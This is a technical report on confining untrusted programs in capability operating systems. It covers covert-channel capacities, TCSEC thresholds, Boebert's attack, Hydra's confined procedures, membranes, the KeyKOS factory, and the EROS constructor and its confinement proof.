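Gligor applies the method to two channels in Secure Xenix on an IBM personal computer. In one, the sender either fills the system's table of files in use or leaves room in it, and the receiver tries to open a file. This channel's capacity is 47.63 bits a second, enough to leak the key in five to six seconds. In the other, the receiver tries to remove a directory, which the system refuses to do if the sender has put a file in it. Removing a directory was slow on that machine, so the capacity is only 0.512 bits a second and the key would take more than eight minutes to leak. Both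 figures assume that no other programs are running. Gligor says that other programs can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75 percent, but designers can't assume that any will be running.

### The American thresholds

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, first published in 1983 and adopted as a Defense Department standard in December 1985, graded systems by how well they protected classified data. From grade B2 upwards, developers had to search for covert storage channels and determine the maximum rate of each. From B3, the search had to include timing channels. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a rate above 100 bits a second as "high", because many terminals ran at about that rate and a system that leaks as fast as a terminal prints hardly seems secure. It treats rates below 1 bit a second as acceptable in most settings, but recommends that, where possible, the system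 be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

Here is what these rates mean for a 256-bit key and for a database of one gigabyte, with the noisy channel from the worked example for comparison:

| Capacity (bits per second) | Time to leak the key | Time to leak the database |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (recording threshold) | 43 minutes | 2,500 years |
| 1 (acceptable below this) | 4 minutes | 250 years |
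| 2.9 (worked example) | 88 seconds | 87 years |
| 100 (high above this) | 2.6 seconds | 2.5 years |

Even the "high" rate is inconveniently slow for copying the whole database. But every rate in the table is high enough to leak the key within an hour, and whoever has the key may be able to decrypt a copy of the database obtained some other way. Millen makes much the same complaint about the guideline, asking how long a 512-bit key would stay secret at 1 bit a second (less than nine minutes). He adds that the 100-bit figure came from the teletypes of the time, and that hardware channels of thousands of bits a second are nearly unavoidable.

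The thresholds also apply to one channel at a time. Gligor notes that programs can add the rates of several channels together by using them in parallel, but the Criteria do not require developers to consider this. A system with a hundred channels, each just under 1 bit a second, could pass on every channel individually and leak at close to the "high" rate in total. Recording is also little help with timing channels, because the sender is only using the processor or memory, as every program does. Gligor considers it practically impossible to record the use of such channels meaningfully.

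### Overt and covert

The definition of "covert" in the Criteria depends on what the security policy forbids. As Gligor points out, this makes it hard to separate a covert channel from an ordinary flaw in the system. If a bug let the tax program write the accounts into its author's directory, the leak would violate the policy but go through an ordinary file.

In this report, an overt channel is a path meant to carry data, such as a file, a message or shared memory, even when a program misuses it. A covert channel is a path not meant to carry data. In a covert storage channel, the receiver learns from the system's state, such as a lock or a full disk. In a timing channel, it learns from when something happens or how long it takes. The disk arm is a timing channel by this definition, because the order in which two requests finish depends on when each one finishes. The bill is still a legitimate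 channel.

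## Why a capability system can confine a program

Capabilities can close a program's overt channels to everyone but its caller, without anyone inspecting the program's code. The argument does not depend on any particular system. Running programs, files and directories are all objects, and each object is a node in a graph. An arrow runs from each holder of a capability to the object that the capability names. A program can read, write or send a message only along its own arrows, so the customer needs to know which arrows the tax program starts with and which it could gain later.

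### How a program gains a capability

In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) lists every way a program can come to hold a capability for another object, and summarizes them as "only connectivity begets connectivity". The program may have the capability from the start, usually because its creator put it there. It may create the other object itself, in which case it is at first the only holder. If both already exist, a third object may send the program a copy of the capability in a message, but the sender must hold capabilities for both the object and the program. The program cannot gain a capability by rearranging the ones it has, since it can only move or discard them.

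### An example with four objects

Suppose the customer's shell has just created the tax program from its author's code. The table shows what each object may do to the others. The accounts are plain data and hold no capabilities.

| Holder | Customer's shell | Tax program | Accounts | Author's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's shell | | call | read, write | call |
| Tax program | reply | | read | nothing |
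| Accounts | nothing | nothing | | nothing |
| Author's program | nothing | nothing | nothing | |

In Miller's model, a reply also requires a capability. A caller that needs an answer creates a small object to receive it and sends a capability for that object with the call.

The tax program did not start with a capability for the author's program, and it cannot get one by creating that program, which already exists. It can create a scratch file or a helper program, but these start with no capabilities except copies of its own. To receive a capability for the author's program, it would need a sender that could reach both programs, and only the customer's shell can. For the same reason, the author's program cannot get a capability for the tax program, the accounts or the scratch file unless the shell sends one.

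The same reasoning applies after any of these steps, so the tax program's data can leave only through the customer's shell, however long the program runs and whatever its code does.

Confinement depends on who holds capabilities for the tax program as much as on which capabilities the tax program holds. If the author's program held a capability for the running tax program, it could send the tax program a capability for one of the author's files, and the tax program could then write the customer's accounts there. The customer therefore has to create a new instance of the tax program rather than accept one that the author has already started.

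### Adding one shared file

Suppose the author asks for an error log, and the customer agrees. The tax program starts with a capability to write to the log, and the author's program has one to read it. Neither program can ever get a capability for the other, by the same reasoning as before, but the tax program can write the accounts into the log and the author's program can read them. The author has no permission to read the accounts file, but he has the authority to learn what is in it. If the log can hold capabilities as well as data, the tax program can even store its capability for the accounts file there, which lets the author keep reading the file as the customer updates it.

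Preventing the two programs from reaching each other is therefore not enough. The simplest safe rule is that the tax program cannot write to or call anything outside, except to reply to its caller. A looser rule would let it write to objects that no outsider can read, but the customer would have to find out who holds capabilities for each object.

Reading from outside looks harmless by comparison. If the author's program writes a file of tax tables and the tax program only reads it, the tax program receives data without sending any out, at least through overt channels.

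### From read-only to transitively read-only

Suppose the author supplies his tables in a directory, and the customer gives the tax program a read-only capability for it. A directory in a capability system is an object that holds capabilities. The tax program cannot change what the directory holds, but it can fetch capabilities from it, because fetching counts as reading. If one of these capabilities permits writing to one of the author's files, the tax program can use it to write the accounts into that file without modifying the directory.

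The customer could search the directory for writable capabilities first. She would also have to search every subdirectory, and the author could add a writable capability as soon as she finished. Alternatively, the kernel could reduce every capability that the program fetches through a read-only one to read-only. This would prevent the program from writing to files in the directory itself. But if the program fetches a subdirectory, it gets an ordinary read-only capability, through which it can fetch writable capabilities unless the kernel applies the restriction there too.

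The restriction therefore has to extend to every capability that a program fetches through a restricted one. A transitively read-only capability permits only reading, and the kernel makes every capability fetched through it transitively read-only too, so no chain of fetches can yield permission to write. The kernel weakens each capability when the program fetches it, so the restriction also covers any capabilities the author adds later. KeyKOS calls such a capability a sense key, and EROS gets the same effect from its weak access right.

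Programs, unlike files and directories, have no obvious read-only form. Any call to the author's printing service can carry data, so either a capability for the service has to become useless when the tax program fetches it, or the call has to start a confined program.

### The objection that holders can copy capabilities

For years, some researchers held that capability systems could not confine programs. Miller and colleagues quote several of them. Karger wrote in 1988 that such systems had "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem", and Gong argued in 1989 that the right to use a capability includes the right to grant it to others. If the tax program can copy its capability for the accounts to anyone, the customer loses control of the accounts once the program starts. Wallach and three co-authors made a similar case against capabilities for Java in 1997. They argued that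 every piece of code that holds a capability must be trusted to protect it, and that the number of such pieces has no limit when programs arrive over a network.

Miller and colleagues reply that copying a capability to someone requires a channel to that person, and that in these systems capabilities also govern the channels. The tax program may copy its capability for the accounts any number of times, but it can send the copies only to objects it can already reach. Miller and colleagues suspect that the objection comes from thinking of capabilities as door keys, which a person can copy and hand to anyone. Some real systems do work like that, such as SPKI, where a permission is a signed certificate that its holder can send to anybody, and the objection is correct there. Wallach and his co-authors did recognise that two programs must be able to communicate before they can share capabilities,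 but they seem to have overlooked that a system can prevent programs from communicating.

Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy stress in *SCOLL* that a capability moves only if one program offers it and the other accepts it. They think the older take-grant model, which treats passing a capability as a right that one party can exercise alone, led people to underestimate what capability systems can confine.

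The reply seems to answer the objection as its proponents stated it, and part of the dispute was over what counts as a capability system. Karger asserted that capability systems are fundamentally unable to confine programs, but eight pages later in the same work he wrote that KeyKOS achieves confinement through its factories.

### Boebert's attack

The most influential argument on the other side was a specific attack that Boebert published in 1984. It was meant to show that capabilities cannot enforce the *-property. In terms of the running example, the author's program is Unclassified and may read and write the tax tables, while the tax program is Secret and may only read them:

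1. The author's program stores its own read-write capability for the tables in the tables.
2. The tax program reads that capability out.
3. The tax program uses it to write the accounts into the tables, where the author's program reads them.

This leak works like the directory leak, except that the writable capability leads back to the directory it came from. A transitively read-only capability would stop it at the second step. Miller and colleagues instead give every object separate rights for reading data and for reading capabilities. If no program may read or write capabilities across the two levels, the tax program can read the figures in the tables but cannot fetch the capability. Boebert assumed that a program could send a capability wherever it could send data, but most capability systems prevent that.

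Miller and Shapiro show that the customer could also build a safe one-way path herself. Their "data diode" is a small trusted program that stores one integer. It provides one capability for writing the integer and another for reading it, and it rejects anything that is not an integer. The customer gives the write capability to the author's program and the read capability to the tax program, so tax rates can come in but nothing can overtly go back. A cautious analysis based only on the graph would have to assume that the diode might pass capabilities along. The customer can rule this out only by knowing what the diode's code does.

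Miller and Shapiro also traced what became of the attack. Boebert wrote in 2003 that his paper was no more than an offhand remark, and that it was important because it prompted a later paper by Kain and Landwehr. That paper made much the same claim of impossibility, and its only support was a summary of Boebert's paper.

### What the reply assumes

The argument for confinement depends on the system keeping capabilities separate from data. In Amoeba, an operating system that uses password capabilities, a capability is a string of bits that any program can store and send. The tax program's author could include the string for one of his own files as a constant in the code. Even if the customer started the program with an empty list of capabilities, it could still write the customer's data to that file. Miller and colleagues note that designers of some later password systems found ways to avoid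 this problem.

There must also be no names that work for everyone. If any program can open a file by typing its path, then every program in effect has an arrow to that file. Programming languages can have the same defect. In Java and Smalltalk, code can change variables that belong to a whole class, so two objects that hold no references to each other can communicate through such a variable. Miller explains that Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, prevents this by letting these variables hold data only if that data and everything reachable from it can never change. C++ lets a program turn an integer into a pointer, and so reach an object by guessing its address. Unix programs can pass file descriptors to each other through sockets, but access control lists decide who may use a socket, so whether a descriptor stays confined depends on those lists.

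Finally, the customer must trust whatever creates the program. Miller and Shapiro compare a pocket calculator with a calculation service on its maker's website. A person who distrusts the maker can still type her finances into the calculator because she can see that no wires come out of it, but she can't see what the website connects to. A trusted creator makes the tax program like the calculator by taking only code from the author and all the starting capabilities from the customer. In KeyKOS, the factory does this and checks for capabilities that could leak data.

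### Overt confinement only

None of this rules out covert channels. Miller and Shapiro claim only "overt" confinement, arguing that models and specifications cover only the effects that a system's rules provide for.

The connectivity argument rules out leaks 0 to 3 on Lampson's list. The tax program can't keep the accounts for another caller, because only the customer can call this instance, and it has no capability for a file or process through which its author could collect them. The bill can still leak data because it has to reach the author. The program can also signal its author through file locks if the two share any file, even just for reading, and it can signal by varying the load on the system.

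Even the data diode can leak in this way. Murray (2010), in *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns*, tested a version of it with a model checker, a tool that explores every state a model can reach. The checker found no overt way for secret data to reach the less secret side. But the diode could serve only one side at a time, so when both sides ran concurrently, it would refuse a write from the author's program while the tax program was reading. The tax program could therefore send a bit by choosing whether to read. Murray put a separate forwarding object in front of each side, and the checker then found no covert channel. His model does not represent how long anything takes, so this result does not rule out timing channels.

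### Confined procedures in Hydra

The customer in these examples chooses all of the tax program's starting capabilities. Hydra, an operating system developed at Carnegie-Mellon University, could also confine a program that came with capabilities its author had chosen and the customer could not see. *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* (Cohen and Jefferson, 1975) describes how.

A Hydra procedure is an object that contains code, the author's capabilities, and empty slots for those that the caller will pass. On each call, the kernel creates a new environment, copies the author's capabilities into it and fills the slots with the caller's. Every capability has 24 bits for rights, including a general modify right. To change an object in any way, a program needs both this right and the right to make that particular change. To confine a procedure, the caller removes the modify right from her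 own capability for it before calling it. The kernel then removes the modify right from every capability that the new environment inherits from the author, but not from those she passes in.

Cohen and Jefferson's example is a tax program. A user named Nelson passes it an object containing his income data and expects the completed form back in the same object. The program also has a capability for an object that it shares with a spy, but that capability has lost the modify right, so the program cannot write to the object. It can still create scratch objects and write to those, because no capability for them can get out. If it calls another of its author's procedures, the kernel confines that one too, since the program's capability for it has also lost the modify right. A procedure that Nelson passes in with the modify right intact runs unconfined, because he vouches for it by passing it. Cohen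 and Jefferson present this as a relaxation of Lampson's transitivity rule, although Lampson's rule already made an exception for programs that the customer trusts.

Hydra also had transitively read-only capabilities, which depended on a second right in addition to the modify right. When a program fetched a capability through one that lacked this second right, the kernel removed both rights from the fetched capability. Because the two rights were separate, a program could copy a read-only structure and change the copy without gaining permission to change the objects that the copy led to.

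Another Hydra right controls whether a program can store a capability outside its own environment. Critics such as Gong said capability systems could not restrict copying in this way. Cohen and Jefferson point out, however, that withholding the right does not confine data, because the program can create a new object, copy the data into it and share that object instead. To confine the data, the customer has to remove the modify right from the procedure.

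This method disables all of the author's writable capabilities, even the harmless ones, so an honest program that keeps notes in its own file would fail partway through. The program also can't send a bill, a problem that Hydra's designers left unsolved. They acknowledged, too, that a confined procedure could still signal through its pattern of memory use.

### Membranes

A customer may want the tax program to use an outside object, such as one that represents her bank, while it runs, and to cut off its access afterwards. She can give it a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes messages on to the bank until she switches it off. Redell described this arrangement, now called a caretaker, in 1974. But if the bank replies with a capability for one of her savings accounts, the tax program holds that capability directly and can keep using it after she switches off the forwarder.

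A membrane closes the gap by wrapping every reference that crosses in either direction. The tax program gets a new forwarder in place of the savings account, and the bank gets one in place of anything the tax program sends. Each new forwarder wraps the references that pass through it in the same way. According to Miller, this keeps the two sides apart even if both try to stay connected. The customer can then cut every path between them at once.

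People first proposed membranes as a way to withdraw access (Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy, 2005, *Capability confinement by membranes*). Wrapping alone doesn't confine anything. Account numbers are plain data, so they pass through a forwarder like any other message, and switching the membrane off doesn't retrieve them. To confine the tax program, the forwarders would also have to restrict what its messages may contain, for example by letting it choose only from a fixed list of requests. If the bank were working with the author, this would reduce the leak but not stop it, because the tax program could still encode data in which requests it chose and in what order.

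Jaradin and colleagues use the same word for a different mechanism, in which the system keeps a set of references that a program may use. Attempts to use any other reference fail, even if the program knows of it. This is easier to check than a web of forwarders, and the set can change while the program runs. But it separates naming an object from having permission to use it, as access control lists do, and it can bring back a weakness of those lists called the confused deputy problem. In this problem, a caller tricks a program into using the program's own permissions on something that the caller can name but not use. Jaradin and colleagues therefore recommend distributing capabilities carefully and using their mechanism only as a fallback. Wrapping avoids the problem because the wrapped reference is different from the original.

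The wrapping code belongs to the trusted computing base, since one reference it fails to wrap could give the tax program direct access. In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) gave the first general machine-checked specifications of membranes and caretakers, for a concurrent language with shared mutable data. They proved that if a program hands out only properly wrapped values, untrusted code cannot violate the conditions the program maintains on its internal state.

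## The KeyKOS factory

The factory mechanism in KeyKOS, an operating system in commercial use in the 1980s, creates a new instance of the author's program for each customer. Before handing over any data, a customer can use the factory to check whether that instance would hold any capability that could be used to send her data to someone else. With Hydra's confined procedures, she might not learn that an honest program needed a writable capability until the program failed.

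Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, began work on KeyKOS in 1975 under the name Gnosis. According to *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Hardy and colleagues, 1992), the company wanted more accurate accounting than any system then offered, round-the-clock service, and strong protection for customers who shared a machine but did not trust each other. The paper dates the first production use to January 1983. The *KeyKOS Documentation* from Agorics, which later licensed the system, gives 1981 and mentions credit card processing.

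Norman Hardy, one of the designers, applied for a patent on the factory in December 1983. Hardy (1986) writes in *Computer security system* that the customer worries the program will copy her data, while the program's author worries she will copy his program.

### Pages, nodes and domains

KeyKOS calls capabilities keys. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) describes two units of storage. A page holds 4,096 bytes of data and no keys, while a node has 16 slots for keys and holds no ordinary data.

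A domain is roughly what other systems call a process. It consists of a running program, its memory and its keys. The program refers to its keys by slot number, much as an seL4 program does. To use another domain's services, it needs an entry key for that domain, which lets it send a message of up to 4,096 bytes and four keys. In an ordinary call, the kernel supplies one of the four, a key for the reply. KeyKOS has no files. Domains and their memory last until someone deletes them, even through power failures, because the kernel saves the whole system to disk every few minutes.

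A domain also needs keys to use storage and processor time. It gets pages and nodes from a space bank, and whoever controls the bank can reclaim everything it has allocated. A meter holds processor time, which counts down as the domain runs. When the meter reaches zero, the domain stops until someone adds more time.

A customer can therefore supply a program's storage and time from her own bank and meter, as Lampson had proposed for time. The meter only partly satisfies his enforcement rule, because it limits the time a program can use but doesn't use up any time left over. The machine's load can therefore still vary with the data.

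### Building and sealing a factory

The tax program's author starts by calling the factory creator, a trusted domain that is present from the system's first start. He passes it keys for a space bank and a meter of his own, and it returns a builder's key for an empty factory. With this key he can install up to 19 components, each of them a key. One leads to his program, two are for handling faults, and the program can use the other 16 as it needs, for example to read his tax tables.

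The author has to install each component as one of three kinds: a sensory key, which can neither write nor send anything; a requestor's key, which leads to another factory; or a hole. The factory tests the two harmless kinds. It calls a kernel function to classify a supposed sensory key, and it calls the domain creator that made all the system's factories to test a supposed requestor's key. If a key fails its test, the author can install it only as a hole. The factory keeps a list of its holes.

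The author then seals the factory and receives a requestor's key, which he can copy to any number of customers. After that he cannot install another hole or another requestor's key. He can still replace sensory components, including his program if it is one, so later customers may get a different version. The factory's check remains valid because it depends only on which keys the program could hold, though a check based on reading the code would be defeated. Hardy also describes a variant in which the author can lock the factory against any further change.

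### Which keys are holes

A hole is any component that is neither sensory nor a requestor's key. This depends on the type of the key, not on what the object behind it does. An entry key is always a hole, even if it leads to a domain that only computes square roots, because a message to that domain can carry the customer's accounts.

Sense keys, KeyKOS's transitively read-only capabilities, are sensory and pass the check. Hardy (1985), in *KeyKOS Architecture*, gives the exact rules for what a program gets when it fetches a key through one:

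| Key in the node | What the program gets |
|---|---|
| Any key that permits fetching from a node | A sense key for that node |
| Page key | A read-only key for that page |
| Segment key (for a larger region of memory) | A read-only key that cannot call the segment's keeper |
| Number, or one of a few harmless kernel tools | The same key |
| Anything else, including an entry key | A null key, which yields only zero |

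The author can therefore install a sense key for a node that leads to his tax tables. The program can read everything beneath that node, including tables he adds later. If he puts an entry key for his printing service there, the program gets a null key instead.

The rule about segments blocks one way to leak data, through the addresses a program tries to read. When a program uses an address in a segment with no memory behind it, the kernel calls a domain known as the segment's keeper and passes that address to it. If the tax program's author had written the keeper for an otherwise empty segment, the program could send him the customer's income of $58,000 by trying to read address 58,000.

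Rajunas and colleagues use a key to the builder's own space bank as their example of a key that fails the test. A space bank is a domain, so its key is an entry key and therefore a hole, though it may look harmless because the program needs scratch storage. They warn that the program would use this storage to copy the customer's data, but don't explain how the builder would read the copies. The "bank" could be the builder's own program, which obtains real pages and keeps a key to each one it passes on.

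Even a genuine bank would leak some information, because banks measure how much storage they have sold. The tax program could buy 58 pages, and the author could get the number from his bank. Saltzer found the same kind of leak in the number of files a program creates.

### Comparing holes with a reference factory

The customer now has a requestor's key from an author she doesn't trust. It might lead to an ordinary domain that the author has programmed to imitate a harmless factory, so she can't rely on its answers. Instead, she gets a new factory from the factory creator, installs any holes she is willing to accept, and seals it. She then calls this reference factory and passes it the requestor's key from the author.

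The reference factory first uses the domain creator for factories to confirm that the key leads to a real factory. It then compares the two lists of holes, key by key. It returns 0 if every hole in the author's factory is also in hers, 1 if at least one is not, and 2 if the key is not a requestor's key. A result of 1 does not identify the missing hole. The comparison does not depend on the program's code, so for overt channels it meets Lampson's aim of confining an arbitrary program.

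The tax program may itself need someone else's program, such as a currency converter. An entry key for a running converter would be a hole, because the converter could pass on what it receives. The author can instead install the requestor's key for the converter's factory, which lets each instance of the tax program obtain a converter of its own. His factory then adds the converter factory's holes to its list. If D(F) is the set of holes installed directly in factory F, and G₁ to Gₙ are the factories whose requestor's keys it contains, the full set is

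H(F) = D(F) ∪ H(G₁) ∪ … ∪ H(Gₙ).

The customer's reference factory R accepts F exactly when H(F) ⊆ H(R). Her single check therefore covers the tax program, the converter and anything the converter obtains from further factories. The result also stays valid. A factory issues requestor's keys only after its builder has sealed it, so the converter's factory cannot gain a hole later.

This applies Lampson's transitivity rule before the program runs. His exception for programs that the customer trusts also has a counterpart, in which the author can install a requestor's key as a hole. The list then contains that key but not the holes of the factory behind it. Hardy recommends this for a public utility that customers trust more than they would trust each of its holes separately.

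The original list is conservative because it keeps every hole the author has ever installed, even one he later replaced with a sensory key. In Hardy's variant, the factory removes a hole from the list once no remaining component accounts for it, so an author can remove a hole when customers object to it.

### A private instance that keeps its memory

If she is satisfied, the customer calls the author's factory with keys for her space bank and her meter. She also passes one more key if the program needs something she must choose, such as a printer. The factory builds a new domain from nodes it gets from her bank, sets it to run on her meter, and gives it a key for fetching the installed components. The new instance then starts, sets itself up and sends her an entry key. She passes it her accounts only after this, so neither the factory nor the author has received them.

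Most programs also need memory for their variables. A writable key for the author's own memory would be a hole, so KeyKOS provides a factory without holes that makes "virtual copies". An instance starts by reading the author's pages. The first time it tries to write to a page, the keeper of its copy gets a new page from the customer's bank, copies the old page's contents into it and uses it in place of the old one. The author has no key for the new page.

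KeyKOS domains keep their memory between calls, contrary to Lampson's rule of memorylessness, so the tax program can keep last year's accounts for the next time the customer calls it. The program's author cannot get those accounts because he has no key to her instance. If he calls his own factory, he gets another instance with its own memory. When the customer has finished, she can reclaim the storage, which destroys everything her instance stored.

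The accountant must still take care herself. If she runs two clients' accounts through one instance and then gives one client a key to it, she recreates Lampson's leak 0, since the program could return the other client's figures. She should get a new instance for each client. The factory also checks only the keys that come from the builder. If she gives the instance an entry key for a service that works with the author, she opens a path for leaks that no check on the factory could have found.

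### A secret algorithm and secret data

Rajunas and colleagues work through a case with two owners. One has a proprietary algorithm that others may use but not copy, and the other has proprietary data that the algorithm may process but not copy. Suppose the tax program contains a secret method for finding deductions, and the customer has found no holes in its factory. Once she has obtained an instance and passed it her accounts, the relevant keys are these:

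| Holder | Keys |
|---|---|
| Author | Builder's key for the factory; keys for his own program and tables; on request, an entry key for the factory's domain creator |
| Customer | Requestor's key for the factory; entry key for her instance; keys for her space bank, meter and accounts |
| Instance | Keys for reading the program and tables; the customer's bank and meter keys; an entry key for the domain creator; the key for the accounts; a key for replying to the customer |

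The instance has no key for sending the accounts to the author, and he has no key for requesting them. He does have access to the factory's own domain creator, which builds all the factory's instances. The domain creator can turn an entry key for an instance into a domain key, which gives complete access to what is inside. But the author would first need an entry key for the customer's instance, and he doesn't have one. If the instance breaks down, the customer can choose to give him one so that he can look for the fault, but he can then also see any of her data that the instance holds.

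The customer's entry key lets her send messages to the instance but not read its code. However, she also supplies the space bank that provides the instance's nodes, and a counterfeit bank could keep keys to those nodes and use the keys to reach the author's program. The factory therefore requires an official space bank, meaning one provided by the system, and it can verify that a bank is official. The customer can use an official bank to destroy the instance but not to read it.

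A meter can also have a keeper. When the meter's time runs out, the keeper receives a key for restarting the instance. The domain creator will not turn a restart key into a domain key. Hardy explains that meter keepers could otherwise get into domains "where they are not welcome".

The factory protects the author only against copying. By submitting many slightly different sets of accounts, the customer may still be able to work out how the program finds deductions. Since a confined program may return anything to its caller, the author also has to make sure the program doesn't return the secret method.

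### Discretion, and accepting a hole for billing

Rajunas and colleagues measure a factory's "discretion" by the set of holes it permits in its instances, so two factories cannot always be ranked. If one tax program has a hole to a billing service and another has a hole to a printing service, neither is more discreet, and which one a customer should prefer depends on which service she trusts.

An author may want a royalty for each tax return. To charge it automatically, his program needs an entry key for a billing service, so the customer's check against an empty reference factory returns 1. If the computer centre runs the billing service and the customer trusts the centre, she can get a copy of the same key from it, install the copy as a hole in a new reference factory, and repeat the check. If the result is now 0, the billing service is the only outside domain to which the author's components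 let the instance send her data. A copy of the key from the author would produce the same result, but she would have to trust him about where it led.

This does not limit what the instance sends through the hole. The instance could put all of her accounts into the message, so she has to trust the billing service's code, as Rajunas and colleagues say of any hole. If the service accepts only a request to charge a fixed fee, the author learns how many returns she has had prepared and perhaps when. If it lets the program choose the amount, the program can encode data in the bill, as in Lampson's leak 4. Under his masking rule, the customer would set the amount. The billing service could be written to require that, but the factory doesn't enforce it.

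Unlike Hydra's confined procedures, a factory therefore lets an honest author send bills, and a customer can see in advance that the program has some outside connection. An author who accepts a flat fee could avoid the hole by charging for the requestor's key.

### The code that customers had to trust

According to Rajunas and colleagues, KeyKOS's security depended on 25,000 lines of assembler in the kernel and another 25,000 lines in domains, including the official space bank, the factory creator, and the programs that authenticated users and kept a directory of them. By 1992, according to Bomberger and colleagues, the designers had rewritten the kernel in about 20,000 lines of C and fewer than 2,000 of assembler. Those figures do not include the trusted domains.

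Hardy's patent names only three domains that others must trust: the factory creator, the domain that makes domain creators, and the one that makes the domains holding the lists of holes. He thought users could test everything else with these and the kernel. That list seems too short for confinement. If a faulty space bank gave the same page to the customer's instance and to the author, the two could communicate through it even if the factory had no holes. Rajunas and colleagues do count the space bank as trusted.

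The kernel has no rules about factories or holes. *Capabilities support custom security policies*, a later note by a member of the KeyKOS development group, describes the factory as a security policy written entirely in user code, which only its users need to trust. The note argues that formal models in which capabilities cannot confine programs cover only what the bare kernel provides. This is a fair answer, but it makes the factory's code part of the trusted computing base for any customer who relies on the factory.

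### Timing channels and missing proofs

Rajunas and colleagues said that conventional storage channels, such as shared files and variables, did not exist in KeyKOS, because domains share nothing unless someone explicitly arranges it. This also prevents Lampson's leak 5, which signals through file locks, at least for a factory without holes. In KeyKOS, an object that works like a lockable file is a domain, so the program would need an entry key to use it.

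They conceded that timing channels existed. A domain could time its access to a shared read-only page and perhaps tell whether the page was already in memory. It could also notice a delay when it called a domain that the kernel had to fetch from disk, or one that was busy with another caller. They also mentioned some obscure signals that depend on how certain processor instructions behave when interrupted.

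They thought the activity of other domains tended to obscure the signals from pages and calls. Such noise is weak protection, as Mullen had demonstrated on Multics.

The factory itself supplies the shared pages. The author can read the pages of his own program, and every instance reads the same pages until it writes to them. The tax program could send a bit by either reading a certain page or not, and the author could receive it by timing his own access to that page. The program could also try to signal by keeping the factory's domain creator busy, since the author can get an entry key to it. The customer's check would not detect either channel, because the program pages need only sensory keys and the factory gives each instance the key to the domain creator.

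Rajunas and colleagues traced the most promising channels to the system clock and said that virtualizing it would close them all. IBM had tried this experimentally but did not sell it. Rajunas and colleagues were probably too optimistic, since programs can make their own clocks.

The designers based their case for overt confinement on how keys connect domains, and assumed that the kernel, the space banks and the factories worked as described. In his patent, Hardy named a mathematical proof of the basic architecture as one of the main security issues, but wrote only that he believed such a proof was possible. Key Logic, which took over KeyKOS in 1985, also published a formal security model, but a model alone does not show that 50,000 lines of code conform to it.

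Commercial use also could not show whether the factory's confinement check worked. Bomberger and colleagues report that several machines ran for more than three years without a logical interruption of service. That is good evidence of reliability, but a leak of a customer's accounts would not have interrupted service. A later proof covered the version of the check used in EROS, KeyKOS's successor, where the constructor replaced the factory.

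## The EROS constructor and the proof of its confinement check

EROS, the Extremely Reliable Operating System, was a research system that Jonathan Shapiro began in 1991 at the University of Pennsylvania. He rebuilt the KeyKOS design from its published documentation, because the company that owned KeyKOS had collapsed and getting a licence was impractical. Nobody put EROS into production use, and work on it stopped in 2005. But its designers proved mathematically that its confinement check works, a proof that the designers of KeyKOS had only believed possible.

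### From factory to constructor

The constructor does the same job as the factory. The tax program's author installs the starting capabilities and seals the constructor, and each customer then gets an instance that runs on her own storage and processor time. *The EROS Constructor* (Shapiro, 2005) explained the changes to the developers of the GNU Hurd, a free-software operating system, who were considering a similar design for it.

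Authors get their empty constructors from the metaconstructor, a trusted program that replaces KeyKOS's factory creator. The customer's check is also simpler than in KeyKOS, where she set up a reference factory and had it compare two lists of holes. In EROS she asks the author's constructor whether a new instance would have any capability to the outside world apart from those she provides. The constructor answers yes or no in constant time, however many capabilities the program has. It can do this by testing each capability when the author installs it and keeping a running result. If the answer is yes, she doesn't learn which capability is responsible. As Shapiro puts the question, she also has no way to list holes she would accept, such as a billing service she trusts.

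The answer is useless if the author has written a fake constructor that always says no. The metaconstructor creates the genuine constructors and, like every constructor, can identify the processes it has created. The customer therefore asks her metaconstructor whether it created the author's constructor. She got her capability for the metaconstructor from the software that set up her account, and EROS doesn't let even the machine's administrator change it. Shapiro calls this the end of the chain of trust.

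Shapiro admits that an attacker could break the chain. Suppose the attacker gets the customer's shell to use a false metaconstructor and gets her to use a fake constructor. The false metaconstructor identifies the fake as genuine, the fake reports that the tax program is confined, and she hands over her accounts. Shapiro thought this would be hard to arrange unless the shell was very badly written. For inexperienced users, he suggested that an administrator might let only the software installer create constructors. That would limit who can add genuine constructors, but a fake one is an ordinary program not made by the metaconstructor, so the customer would still depend on her shell using the right metaconstructor. KeyKOS had the same weakness, since a false factory creator could have supplied a false reference factory.

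Later that month, Shapiro told the Hurd developers that the EROS shell performs the confinement check all the time, while most other programs don't perform it. He said they don't need to because the check is transitive, so the shell's single check covers everything the new program starts. Every time EROS creates a process, it separately checks that the process's storage comes from an authentic space bank, because nothing can be guaranteed about the behaviour of a program that lacks exclusive access to its own memory. This second check later caused most of the trouble with the Hurd developers.

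### The weak access right

EROS replaced the sense key, a separate kind of key in KeyKOS, with an access right called weak, which a capability can carry along with its other rights. According to Heiser's (2002) lecture notes, any capability that a program reads or writes through a weak capability becomes read-only and weak. "Weak" and "read-only" are therefore separate restrictions, and a capability is transitively read-only only if it has both.

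Brian Brunswick, a reader of the Hurd mailing list, asked how the system could stop whoever implements a "read-only" object from saving the data the object receives. Brunswick wrote that if any program could offer such objects, it could rename its write operation as a read. Shapiro answered that only objects implemented by the kernel count as transitively read-only. A capability for sending messages to another program never qualifies, just as an entry key in KeyKOS always counts as a hole.

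### What the proof has to show

Shapiro and Samuel Weber published the proof in 2000, in *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism*. The proof applies to a broad class of capability systems, including EROS. It shows that a new program whose starting capabilities pass a few checks will stay confined, whatever it and the other programs do later.

Such a guarantee isn't possible for every kind of access control. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no algorithm can always determine whether a program will ever gain a particular right if a system's designers may choose any rules for changing permissions. Shapiro and Weber could get a definite answer because the rules of a capability system are fixed and simple.

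The requirement is about mutation, which means any change that one object causes in another, directly or through a series of others. A confined program may mutate things outside itself only through channels that its customer has authorized. To prove this, one needs to compare two sets of objects. In simplified form, with P for the new instance, they are:

- mutated(P), the objects that P has actually influenced during some run of the system;
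- mutable(P), the objects that P could ever influence, as calculated from the capabilities that exist when the run starts.

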